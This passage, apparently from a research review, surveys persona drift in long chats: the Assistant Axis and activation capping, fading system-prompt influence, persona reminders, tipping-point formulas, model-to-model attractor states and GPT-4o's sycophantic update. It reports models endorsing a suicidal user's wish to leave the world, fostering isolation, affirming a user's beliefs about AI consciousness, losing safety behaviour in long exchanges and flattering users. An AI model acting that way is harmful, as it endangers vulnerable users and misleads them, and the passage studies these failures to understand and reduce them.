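Therapy-like talk moves a model away from the end of the axis associated with therapists, which is a little surprising. One possible reason is that someone who confides in a chatbot is inviting a friend's reply, which would be less professional than a therapist's. The measurements can't confirm this because they record the model's position on the axis, not which character it adopted.

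The measured shifts may also include ordinary changes of register. Replies about loneliness and replies about code differ in subject and vocabulary, and the activations reflect both differences. The components that separate the roles accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies, and the rest probably reflects content and grammar. Some of the movement in the therapy-like conversations could come from words about feelings, which poets and romantics also use. A model that replied to a grieving user in the style of a coding manual would be a worse assistant, even if it stayed at the assistant end of the axis.

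### The latest message or the whole conversation

On average, the models drifted further from the assistant persona as therapy-like conversations went on. Growing rapport might explain this, but the users' messages might also have become more personal, with the model reacting to each one separately. Lu and colleagues tried to find out how much a single message could predict.

Researchers turned 15,000 user messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent each message's meaning, and used a regression to predict from them where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the model's previous reply (R² of 0.10).

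Lu and colleagues found that a user's message is a good predictor of how close the model will be to the assistant persona, but a poor predictor of how far the model will move from its previous position. On an illustrative scale where higher numbers are closer to the assistant, their results look more like a model that lands near 3 after any confiding message and near 8 after any coding question, regardless of where it was before, than one that moves a unit further away with each confiding message. If rapport did build up step by step in that way, four confiding messages might take the model from 8 to 7, 6, 5 and 4. The message would then predict the change very well, since it is always −1, but it would be a poor guide to the position.

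An R² of 0.10 for the change is roughly what we should expect if nothing carried over, because the change depends on the previous message as well as the latest one. If the latest message accounted for 65% of the variation in position and the rest were random, it would account for about 33% of the variation in the change when successive messages had unrelated effects. If their effects had a correlation of 0.55, which is plausible when people stay on one subject, the figure would be about 10%.

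This is evidence against the idea that a model gradually warms to a user and stays that way, but it does not rule out every effect of the relationship. Between 23% and 47% of the variation in position remains unexplained. Much of that may be chance or detail that the embeddings missed, but some of it could depend on earlier messages. Lu and colleagues also point out that the user's message depends on the conversation. A message such as "I've never told anyone this, but I trust you" is likely only after earlier exchanges have gone well. The regression attributes the whole effect to the latest message, even though that message also contains information about the relationship.

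A better test would put the same message after different histories. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *ContextEcho*, using 57 real sessions in which people worked with AI agents, mostly on software. They copied a session at various points, asked the copy a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant fully in the usual assistant register. A model that said it had no preferences after filler might choose Python after a real session and praise it with some enthusiasm.

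So the earlier text can matter even when the latest message stays the same. This is compatible with the finding that coding keeps models near the assistant persona, because Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, while Ding and colleagues interrupted the work with a personal question. When Ding and colleagues instead asked for the capital of France or the product of 7 and 8, the earlier session made almost no difference. A working session may make a model more willing to express a preference without affecting replies that leave no room for one.

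The shift did not depend on the particular history, though. Shuffled text from real sessions and text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect as the session itself, with differences below 0.02 points. This is evidence against the model responding to what it had been through with this user. Cooperative dialogue in general could still have an effect, because the substituted texts also contained people working with an AI.

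Growing familiarity also doesn't explain the timing well. Across the 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. In one session examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted after a single step of the agent's work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no shift after five steps but a clear one by 25. Replacing the history with a summary made almost no difference on average.

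The size of the shift is much less certain. Claude Sonnet 5's average shift was 0.165 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, but five judges disagreed on whether the shift was positive or negative. The differences between models were larger. In September 2026, Ding and colleagues measured shifts of 1.20 points in Claude Opus 5, 0.16 in Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.01 in GPT-6.

### Activation capping

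Lu and colleagues also looked for a way to keep a model from drifting. Constant steering towards the assistant could impair its other abilities, so they developed activation capping, which intervenes only when the projection falls below a threshold. At each chosen layer, the activations h become

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is the threshold. For example, if v has length 1, τ is 5 and the projection is 2, then min(2 − 5, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 gives min(7 − 5, 0) = 0 and stays as it is. Despite its name, the method sets a floor on how assistant-like the activations are.

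The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections in their original data, close to the average for default replies. They applied it to eight of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

The researchers then replayed several troubling conversations with the same user messages and the cap in place. In one of the original conversations, a simulated user became attached to Llama. The model began with "My primary goal is to provide assistance," but its projection slowly fell, and it later claimed, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before." When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, Llama endorsed the idea. In another, Qwen promised a user who was withdrawing from other people, "I will be with you forever." With the cap, both models remained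 supportive but encouraged contact with other people, and Llama recognised the signs of serious distress.

Llama's claim that it had never met anyone like this user was the kind of thing a devoted companion in a story would say. It can't have been a report, because the model had no record of other users to compare this one with. Even so, a user could easily see Llama's change as a growing bond.

In a third conversation, about AI consciousness, Qwen started cautiously, but the user kept insisting that something more was going on and mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen eventually called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind." With capping, it hedged instead and did not encourage the user's beliefs.

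The user's messages were the same in both versions, so the replays are evidence that the position on the axis helps cause the change in voice. But they are only a few selected cases, and a real user would have sent different messages in response to the capped replies.

Capping requires access to a model's activations, which users and most developers don't have. Ding and colleagues got a similar return to the assistant register with ordinary text. They inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user and included an example of a terse answer. Claude Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. An exchange with the same structure but about unit conversions raised it to 2.00, so part of the effect came from the interruption itself.

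### Other languages, newer models and real users

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) independently reconstructed the axis in Qwen in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. They used only 30 roles and 50 questions, but their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the original, so the direction is not an artifact of one particular set of roles.

The axis is partly specific to English. Yoo and colleagues built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages, and their similarity to the English one ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. Languages with less text on the web generally had axes less like the English one. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.62 despite its large presence online. In all 30 languages, the model's default state was already below the English threshold for capping, so an English cap would alter ordinary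 replies. A model translated the prompts and no one checked the translations, which may have added to the differences.

The axis also captures only part of what people hear as tone. After a coding session, Ding and colleagues steered Qwen back towards the assistant at a single layer. Its projection onto the axis recovered, but its answers did not return to the usual assistant register, and their scores fell slightly. Their method differs from capping, which worked on several later layers and on very different conversations. Still, a reading near the assistant end does not guarantee that a reply will sound like the assistant.

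No one has yet repeated the conversation experiment with human users. The simulated users were told that their purpose was to evoke interesting persona behaviour, which probably made drift more likely than in everyday use. Pairing two models may also have contributed, since *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes how models can drift when they talk to each other with no human involved. Lu and colleagues call for a study with people. They also note that their three models were not among the most advanced and did not write out their reasoning before answering.

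Newer models may keep a more consistent voice. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a test of whether a model's voice, values and stance stay consistent throughout a conversation. GPT-5.4 scored ten out of ten in a conversation with a user who was anxious about long COVID. According to the judge, another model, it stayed warm and slightly literary and picked up the user's joke about an "anxious raccoon" without mocking it. However, the conversation had only three turns. The test also measures consistency rather than distance from the assistant persona, so a model that sounded like a devoted companion throughout could also get full marks.

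## Losing the opening instructions as a conversation grows

A company's system prompt may tell the chat model on its website to be terse and formal. The first few answers follow the instruction. Twenty exchanges later, the model may open with "Great question!" and close with an offer of more help, even though the instruction is still in the context, word for word. The instruction's weakening influence as the conversation grows is a separate cause of persona drift from the conversation's topic, whose effect Lu and colleagues measured along the Assistant Axis.

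### Attention

To compute the next token, a model combines information from all the tokens before it. Attention is the part of the computation that sets how much each earlier token contributes. In "The vase fell off the shelf and it broke", for instance, the word "vase" may contribute heavily when the model processes "it". A model has many attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in a head always add up to 1. The weight on token j is

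αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

where q is a list of d numbers that the head computes from the latest token, and kⱼ is a similar list computed from token j. The better the two lists match, the larger the weight. The sum below the line runs over every token in the context, so each new token takes a little weight from the others.

Suppose a system prompt has 50 tokens and an attention head spreads its attention evenly across all tokens. After 150 tokens of chat, the prompt gets 50/200, or 25%, of the attention. Its share falls to 5% after 950 tokens of chat and 1% after 4,950. Even if each prompt token gets ten times as much attention as a chat token, the prompt's share still falls from 77% to 34% to 9%.

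*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this shrinking share attention decay and proposes it as a reason models stop following their opening instructions. The researchers tracked the share in one attention head of LLaMA2-7B, a small open model from Meta, over 12 conversations. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, rather than falling smoothly as in the example.

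They explain the steps geometrically. In a simplified model, the vectors for tokens the chat model writes stay within a narrow cone of directions set by the text it started from. Vectors for the other speaker's text can point outside this cone, which widens it and increases the range of replies the chat model might give. If this is right, the other speaker's messages weaken the prompt more than the same amount of the chat model's own text does.

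### The self-chat test of 2024

To measure the drift, Li and colleagues had two copies of a model talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. They wrote 100 prompts, covering the model's character, its language, the format of its answers, facts to remember and multiple-choice responses. For example, one copy might be told "Always reply in French" and the other to be joyful all the time.

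After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1. For the French instruction, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. For the joyful character, the question was about the model's most disappointing experience, and the program scored the mood of the answer.

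Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B drifted significantly from its instructions within eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen and could only have picked up from the partner's messages. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Both models are now old, and the result is mainly of historical interest.

The evidence linking drift to attention was also indirect. Li and colleagues measured attention in the 7B model and drift in the 70B one, and they acknowledge showing only that the two occur together. However, they found that increasing attention to the system prompt, with a method they call split-softmax, made the model follow the prompt for longer and harmed its other abilities less than two alternative remedies did.

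### The model's own replies as examples

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, separated the effect of a conversation's length from that of its content. They put an instruction such as "Respond in bullet points" in the user's first message, padded the conversation to 10, 25 or 50 turns with ready-made exchanges, then checked whether the model's answer to a final question complied. They edited all the earlier replies to follow the instruction in one version, edited them all to break it in another, and left them unchanged in a third. The versions built from question-and-answer pairs were almost equally long, averaging 900 to 950 tokens at 10 turns and 4,700 to 4,900 at 50.

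All four models, two from Google's Gemma family and two from Llama 3, followed the instruction much more often when the earlier replies had followed it. This mattered more than whether the instruction appeared at the start, in every message or not at all. The two smaller models usually followed the pattern of the earlier replies even when no message stated the instruction.

A slip back into the usual voice can therefore become an example for later replies. To test whether a model recovers from a slip, Robinette and colleagues took a conversation whose replies had followed the instruction until then and inserted one that broke it, five turns before the final question. The table shows the share of final answers that followed instructions about style.

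| Model and remedy | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, none | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 27B, instruction repeated after a lapse | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Gemma 7B, none | 48% | 54% | 47% |
| Gemma 7B, instruction repeated after a lapse | 70% | 64% | 60% |

Conversation length clearly affected Gemma 2 27B, and repeating the instruction almost removed the effect. Gemma 7B was mediocre at every length. In the larger model, rules about security and forbidden words held up better than style, at 65%, 55% and 58% without a remedy. That may be because most answers wouldn't contain the forbidden word anyway, whereas a style instruction requires the model to do something in every reply.

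The researchers tested older models and did not test system prompts. They also chose instructions that a program can check, so the figures cover bullet points and opening words. A formal or affectionate manner might fade faster or more slowly.

### When to repeat a persona, and what to repeat

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to tone, with much newer models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played a student with moderate or strong ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. DeepSeek also played the friend. The researchers ran 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, 14 from each side. After every four turns, the four models rated the latest stretch of conversation on an 18-item ADHD questionnaire with a maximum score of 54.

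Without any intervention, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so after 14 replies the model had largely stopped acting like a restless, distractible student. The researchers compared this with three kinds of added text: a two-sentence reminder of the persona, the full persona prompt, and a new instruction about whichever parts of the persona had weakened. A separate model wrote the new instruction after seeing how the score on each item had changed. The researchers added the reminder and the full prompt either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved past a threshold.

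| Added text | Timing | Final score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After drift | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona prompt | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona prompt | After drift | 12.9 | 38% |
| Targeted instruction | After drift | 18.9 | 87% |

Waiting for drift before intervening had no overall advantage over a fixed schedule. It also took more interventions, typically four full prompts or five reminders per conversation, compared with three on the fixed schedule. The content of the interventions mattered more than their timing. However, the targeted instructions addressed the same questionnaire items that the researchers used to measure success, so part of the 87% may come from coaching the models on those items. The four models that played the student were also the judges.

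The percentages cover only the period after the second rating, when the added text could first have an effect. Without the added text, the score fell by about 2.4 points per rating over the remaining five intervals, or 12 points. The score fell 20 points in total, so about 8 points were lost between the first two ratings, when the conversation was at most eight turns long. Attention decay would fit this early drop, since the prompt's share shrinks fastest at the beginning. But a student who starts with the worst mishaps of the day before moving on to other things would produce a similar curve, and the study had no human conversations for comparison.

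Each intervention helped only briefly. Leins and colleagues inserted the text for a single reply and then removed it. On the fixed schedule, scores stayed roughly level across intervals with an added prompt and fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the five-point drop includes the steep early decline. Anthropic has used a similar remedy, inserting reminders into long conversations with Claude.

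### Safeguards in long conversations

Trained behaviour can also weaken as a conversation grows. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), a statement about users in distress, acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." For example, ChatGPT may refer a user to a crisis hotline at the first mention of suicide, but much later in the same conversation it could give a reply that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

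The training stays intact during a chat, but its effect on the replies weakens. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened or how many messages it took, but said it was strengthening the safeguards. The hotline reply comes from post-training and not just from the system prompt, so a falling share of attention on that prompt can't be the whole explanation. The accumulated conversation may be overriding what the model learned.

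### A formula for the tipping point

In October 2026, news outlets reported that physicists could predict when a chatbot is about to start producing undesirable output. Live Science's *Physicists develop early warning system* traces the claim to a study by Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University, published in the journal *Patterns* on 8 October. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), a preprint from February, appears to be an earlier version. Both papers describe an internal "compass needle" that swings from desirable to undesirable output.

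Johnson and Huo reduce the whole model to one attention head and represent kinds of content as vectors. In the simplest case, A is the prompt, B is desirable content and D is undesirable content. The needle is an average of everything so far, weighted by attention, and the next output is whichever of B and D matches it better. If the prompt favours B, but B itself is more similar to D than to B (as the formula measures it), each desirable output moves the needle towards D. The switch comes after n* desirable outputs, where

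n* = [(A·B − A·D) × exp(A·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × exp(B·B/T)]

rounded up to a whole number. The exponentials are the attention weights, and T is a constant that depends on the model's design. To take a made-up case with equal weights, suppose the prompt favours B by 5 points and each B shifts the balance by 2 points towards D. The balance goes from 5 to 3, 1 and −1, so the output switches after three desirable ones. If the prompt favours D from the start, the switch is immediate.

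The preprint's evidence is much narrower than the headlines suggest. Johnson and Huo tested six models with 124 to 410 million parameters, including GPT-2 from 2019. None had the post-training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. The formula was right for 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt, but a rule that always predicted an immediate switch would have been right for 13. Both of the formula's errors involved negation, as in "The Earth is not flat", which it counted as flat-Earth content.

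For ChatGPT-4o, the researchers relied on another group's finding that 53% of 1,200 responses to risky prompts contained harmful content. They argue that the pattern of those responses is consistent with their formula, but they could not calculate the formula's values because the model's internal vectors are not public. Townsend (2026), in *Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Are at Risk of Turning Bad*, more cautiously describes the work as being about local models, which run on the user's own device.

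In later tests, Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, report 90% correct forecasts across seven models of up to 12 billion parameters. The Russian newspaper Российская газета, in *Созданная учеными формула ловит момент, когда ИИ начинает давать сомнительные ответы* (2026), reports that the formula matched 18 of 19 switches in the published study, which used seven models from three companies. A count of switches doesn't show how often the formula predicts a switch that doesn't happen, which matters for a warning system.

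It is also unclear whether a long chat has a tipping point. *From drift to snap*, an exploratory forum study of 26 dialogues with one model family, found no rise in variability before instructions failed, though such a rise often precedes a classical tipping point. Johnson and Huo's formula could in principle apply to tone, with B as formal language and D as casual language, but they tested it on content such as misinformation and harmful advice.

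### Dilution, competition and the default voice

*Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) attributes the tipping point to attention that spreads too thin, whereas the same physicists' 2026 formula depends on what the competing text contains. Both explanations could also apply to fading instructions, and they are hard to separate because attention weights add up to 1, so newer text always takes some weight from the system prompt. If length is the problem, any filler should weaken the instruction, but if competition is the problem, filler that breaks the instruction should weaken it far more than filler that follows it.

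Robinette and colleagues' results from conversations of nearly equal length support competition as the explanation, although the collapse of Gemma 2 27B in longer conversations suggests that length matters too. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, also reduced drift without shortening the conversations. They had models talk to each other and changed only the labels in the conversation history, so that each model received every line marked as its own or its partner's. All three models then stayed closer to their assigned personas.

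Experiments that increase attention to the instruction have had mixed results. Robinette and colleagues computed attention to the instruction separately from attention to everything else, then combined the two in a ratio of 60 to 40. In the 50-turn recovery test, Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style instructions rose from 2% to 86%, but Gemma 7B's fell from 47% to 8%, mainly because it often failed to give a proper answer. Gemma 2 27B's improvement doesn't establish that attention decay caused the low compliance, because extra attention to the instruction could also help if the rest of the conversation had begun to influence the model more strongly.

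Position alone is not a good explanation either. According to research summarised in *@skills* (2026), models use the beginning and end of a long context most reliably, and the system prompt is at the beginning. Leins and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that models answer direct questions about their persona consistently even as their spontaneous behaviour drifts. The instruction still affects the model's answers when a question calls for it, so the model hasn't simply lost it.

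A pull towards trained defaults could explain which way the tone shifts once the opening instruction weakens. Leins and colleagues left out students with few or no symptoms because earlier work had found little drift in them, which makes sense if those characters were already close to the model's usual behaviour. However, their low scores also had little room to fall, because the scale starts at zero. Models also don't always return to their defaults. LLaMA2-chat-70B adopted its partner's instruction, and in OpenAI's example the conversation overrode trained caution.

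The most plausible account combines all three explanations. As recent text accumulates, it affects the model's tone more, and the opening instruction affects it less. When that text has no marked style, as is usual with requests for help with a spreadsheet, the model reverts to its default voice. Its first few replies in that voice then become examples for the rest.

### Relaxation or coldness

The same default reply can seem warmer or colder depending on the tone that came before it. For example, a hotel might tell its model to be a formal concierge, and a fitness app might tell the same model to be an enthusiastic coach. The concierge begins with "Certainly, madam. Two appointments remain on Thursday." The coach begins with "SUPERSTAR! Thursday is going to be AMAZING!" After 30 exchanges, both write, "Sure, there are two slots free on Thursday." The hotel guest may think the model has become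 more relaxed with her, while the app's user may wonder whether he did something wrong.

When a model told to be terse goes back to giving answers of its usual length, it could seem to be taking more interest in the user. If the assigned tone is close to the model's default, the model may gradually stop following the instruction without anyone noticing.

Repeating the instruction can also mislead users. In Leins and colleagues' fixed-schedule conversations, the persona held roughly steady just after a prompt was added and faded otherwise, and the friend never saw the prompts. If a companion app repeated "be affectionate" every eight turns, its user might notice the affection cool, hold steady for a while and then cool again, without being able to see why.

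## Conversations between two models, with no human present

If the tone becomes warmer or more intimate when two chat models talk to each other, a human partner can't be the cause. Li and colleagues' self-chat test gave each copy of the model a character to maintain. Other researchers have given the two copies almost no instructions and observed how the conversation developed.

### Claude Opus 4 talking to itself

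The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model, describes such conversations. Anthropic connected two instances of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. Then they thanked each other profusely, and their language became spiritual or poetic. By 30 turns, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, and many included Sanskrit, strings of emoji or almost empty messages. One late message consists of a folded-hands emoji and the stage direction "[Silence]".

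Anthropic counted words and emoji in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. Spiritual vocabulary was typical. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one, 54 times on average. The most extreme endings were unusual, though. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the conversations, and a single conversation with 2,725 spirals accounts for nearly 14 of the average 15 uses per conversation.

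When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and expressed gratitude, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language and the silence. The last stage may therefore occur partly because the instances had to keep sending messages after both had finished.

The model can reach the same state without an invitation to talk about anything. In Anthropic's automated audits, the model had a specific task or role, and about 13% of the audits still reached that state within 50 turns. In one, Claude Opus 4 began by planning a criminal network and ended with "The gateless gate stands open."

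Anthropic says it did not intentionally train the model to do this, and calls the result a "spiritual bliss" attractor. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into from many starting points, as a marble released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom.

Later Claude models settled on other topics. Anthropic repeated the exercise for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, an unofficial summary, the most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (72% of conversations) and Claude Opus 4 (35%), the conversation itself for Claude Haiku 4.5 (50%), and "performativity" for Claude Opus 4.6 (46%). *Section 7*, from the same summary, reports that Mythos Preview talked mostly about uncertainty, and that 55% of its conversations ended in loops of coherent comments about the conversation itself rather than collapsing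 into emoji. The 35% for Opus 4 need not contradict the earlier 90–100%, since a conversation can touch on consciousness without being mainly about it.

Models from other companies can reach the spiritual state too. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations with seven models, telling each one that it was an AI agent talking to another and could explore any topic. DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3 235B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became spiritual or nearly wordless within the first half and stayed that way. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the conversations on a six-stage scale designed for this progression, so the results give little information about where the other three models ended up.

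### Debates on zoos and school uniforms

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, a June 2026 paper by Ko and Geiping, reports a wider range of end states. They had models debate 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns each. In the system prompts, they instructed one model to support a position and the other to oppose it. Each debate began with a neutral message. The main comparison covered seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba and Nvidia, which debated copies of themselves and, in 17 pairings, each other. Claude Opus 4.5 debated only itself, for ten turns, because of the cost.

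The researchers looked for attractors by turning each reply into an embedding of 384 numbers. They subtracted the average embedding for the reply's topic, so that a debate about zoos would not stand out merely because it mentioned animals. If a model has an attractor, its final replies should lie in a similar region whatever the topic, and away from other models' replies. The debates started close together and then separated by model. They also separated when both sides had the neutral role of "discussant", and selected debates ended in similar regions when the researchers ran them three times.

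It is less clear how distinct these regions are. For each model, Ko and Geiping took the average squared distance between its final replies and those of the nearest other model, and divided it by the spread of its own final replies around their centre. The results ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and they treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. But the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups includes the spread within each group. Two equally spread groups with the same centre would score 2.

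Other measurements suggest that each model's final replies fall in a broad region that overlaps with those of other models. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping the final replies by model gave a clustering score of 0.07, compared with −0.03 for grouping them by topic, so the model mattered only slightly more than the topic. The final replies on different topics were closer together than the first replies in only three of the eight models. In the other five, the replies spread out.

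The changes in tone are easier to see. Another model scored the replies for agreement with the previous turn (−1 to 1), praise of the partner or the conversation (0 to 1), and the share of each reply's argument that commented on the conversation itself. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

| Model | Agreement | Praise | Comment on the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.49 → 0.85 | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
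| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.15 → 0.84 | 0.35 → 0.54 | 0.02 → 0.15 |
| Nemotron | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.40 → 0.28 | 0.04 → 0.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.12 → 0.53 | 0.35 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.48 |
| Grok 4.1 | −0.12 → 0.36 | 0.35 → 0.15 | 0.02 → 0.07 |

All six models became more agreeable, even though their instructions put them on opposite sides, but only three became more flattering. GPT-4o mini, debating medical marijuana with itself, ended with variations on "I appreciate the collaborative spirit". Nemotron repeated emphatic slogans, and GPT-4.1 nano kept paraphrasing the same paragraph about responsible students. Claude Haiku wrote, "I need to gently interrupt this pattern," while Claude Opus 4.5 eventually wrote "Stillness shared". The researchers picked these conversations as illustrations, so they don't show how often each ending occurs.

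### What changes the end state

A model's final reply depends partly on its partner. In debates between different models, Ko and Geiping scored each model's final reply on a scale from 0 (where the model ended when debating a copy of itself) to 1 (where its partner ended when debating a copy of itself). GPT-4.1 nano moved the most towards its partners, averaging 0.67, and Claude Haiku moved the least, averaging 0.27.

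A model's tone can depend on which model it is talking to. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku kept asking whether the two sides had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash-Lite became reflective and began to discuss the same question. When Gemini Flash-Lite debated school uniforms with GPT-4o mini, the two models gushed about each other's points until they had almost stopped arguing.

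The opening instructions matter less than one might expect. *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a February 2026 forum post, describes an experiment in which many models talked to themselves for 30 turns, starting from five open-ended prompts. GPT-5.2 tended to design frameworks and procedures, while Grok drifted into what the post calls "word salad". When asked to talk about climbing, the two sides of the GPT-5.2 conversation began with ordinary advice and ended by repeating "Grades are local."

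The researcher then wrote a system prompt that banned frameworks, code and similar habits. GPT-5.2 chatted naturally at first, but by turn 22 it was offering a branching procedure for choosing a ten-minute task. The conversation stayed on climbing only when the ban was combined with the climbing topic. It did so in all three runs, but still became intensely technical. The number of runs is small, and a commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* suspected that the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations had used a different system prompt from the one reported.

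Training also affects how these conversations end. The post compares versions of Olmo, an open model whose developers publish copies from different stages of its training. After an early stage of post-training, the model repeated stock assistant phrases word for word. Late in reinforcement learning, which came afterward, four out of five conversations ended in messages such as "Just being. Together." So post-training can give a model the habits it falls into when nothing else directs the conversation, as well as keeping it businesslike.

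### How a small bias compounds

In a conversation between two models, each reply becomes the message that the other model answers. If both tend to make a conversation slightly warmer, each reply adds to the warmth of the one before. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) offers this as a possible explanation for the spiritual conversations. It compares them to asking ChatGPT to reproduce a picture, then to reproduce the reproduction, hundreds of times. The first copy looks nearly right, but by the end the people in it have become caricatures. Likewise, Claude's slight spiritual leaning would be undetectable in a single answer about flatworm genetics but could build up over many replies.

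A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose warmth runs from 0 to 10, and each reply closes 5% of the gap between the message it answers and a warmth of 9:

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ + 0.05 × (9 − wₙ)

If the opening message has a warmth of 2, the first reply is at 2.35, a difference few readers would notice. But the tenth reply is at 4.8, the thirtieth at 7.5 and the sixtieth at 8.7. If the opening message is at 6 instead, the tenth, thirtieth and sixtieth replies are at 7.2, 8.4 and 8.9. The two conversations start four points apart but are only 0.2 apart by the sixtieth reply, because both move towards a warmth of 9, which acts as an attractor. If the target were 1 instead of 9, both conversations would get colder.

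No experiment has yet measured such a bias one reply at a time, but there is some indirect support. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that two different models often fell into repetition and stayed there, even though they were given only a first sentence, with no system prompt or invitation to explore. However, the study limited replies to 50 tokens, which often cut them off mid-sentence and may have encouraged repetition.

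The accumulated text can also affect answers on a new subject. After the 60-message conversations, Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave six of the models a questionnaire about the world in general. The models described the world as better, safer and more alive than they did without the conversation. The opening instructions alone had a smaller effect.

Compounding is probably not the only cause. The open-ended prompts used by Anthropic and by Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave two AI systems nothing in particular to do, which made their own nature an obvious topic. Lu and colleagues found that this topic moves models away from the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. Two copies of a model may also grow alike without becoming warmer, as Kandra and colleagues' copies of GPT-4o did.

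### What a human partner would change

Two copies of a model share the same habits, so neither is likely to correct the other's. In the toy calculation, suppose a human writes every other message, always with a warmth of 3. If the model responds only to the latest message, every reply has a warmth of 3 + 0.05 × (9 − 3), or 3.3, however long the conversation lasts. Even if the warmth of each human message were halfway between 3 and that of the model's last reply, the replies would rise only to about 3.6. People also get bored or tired, and change the subject or end the conversation.

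Real models read the whole conversation, including their own earlier replies, so their tone could still grow somewhat warmer even if their partner's stays steady. A user may also add to the enthusiasm. *models have some pretty funny attractor states* includes a test in which one copy of Grok played a user who was bored at work and stuck on a spreadsheet. The other copy gave sensible advice on pivot tables. Several turns later, both were announcing fantasy football picks and video game victories in capitals and emoji. The pretend user still had Grok's habits, but a human who always answers enthusiasm with more enthusiasm might have a similar effect.

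These experiments show that models can express thanks and tenderness, and talk of a profound connection, with no human present. A user therefore can't conclude from a model's warmth alone that it is responding to something special about them. The human partner may still affect the model's tone, though. Debates between different models ended differently depending on the partner, and a human's messages differ from a model's far more than Gemini's differ from GPT-4o mini's.

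When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other, their context contains a long record of confidences and gratitude by turn 30. The next affectionate reply might depend on that record as well as on the wording of the latest message.

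## Training for approval: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and later studies

If two copies of a model keep thanking each other effusively, they probably acquired the habit partly in post-training. Developers can strengthen such habits unintentionally, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. The update made the model much more sycophantic, meaning more prone to tell users what they want to hear even when that makes its answers less accurate or candid.

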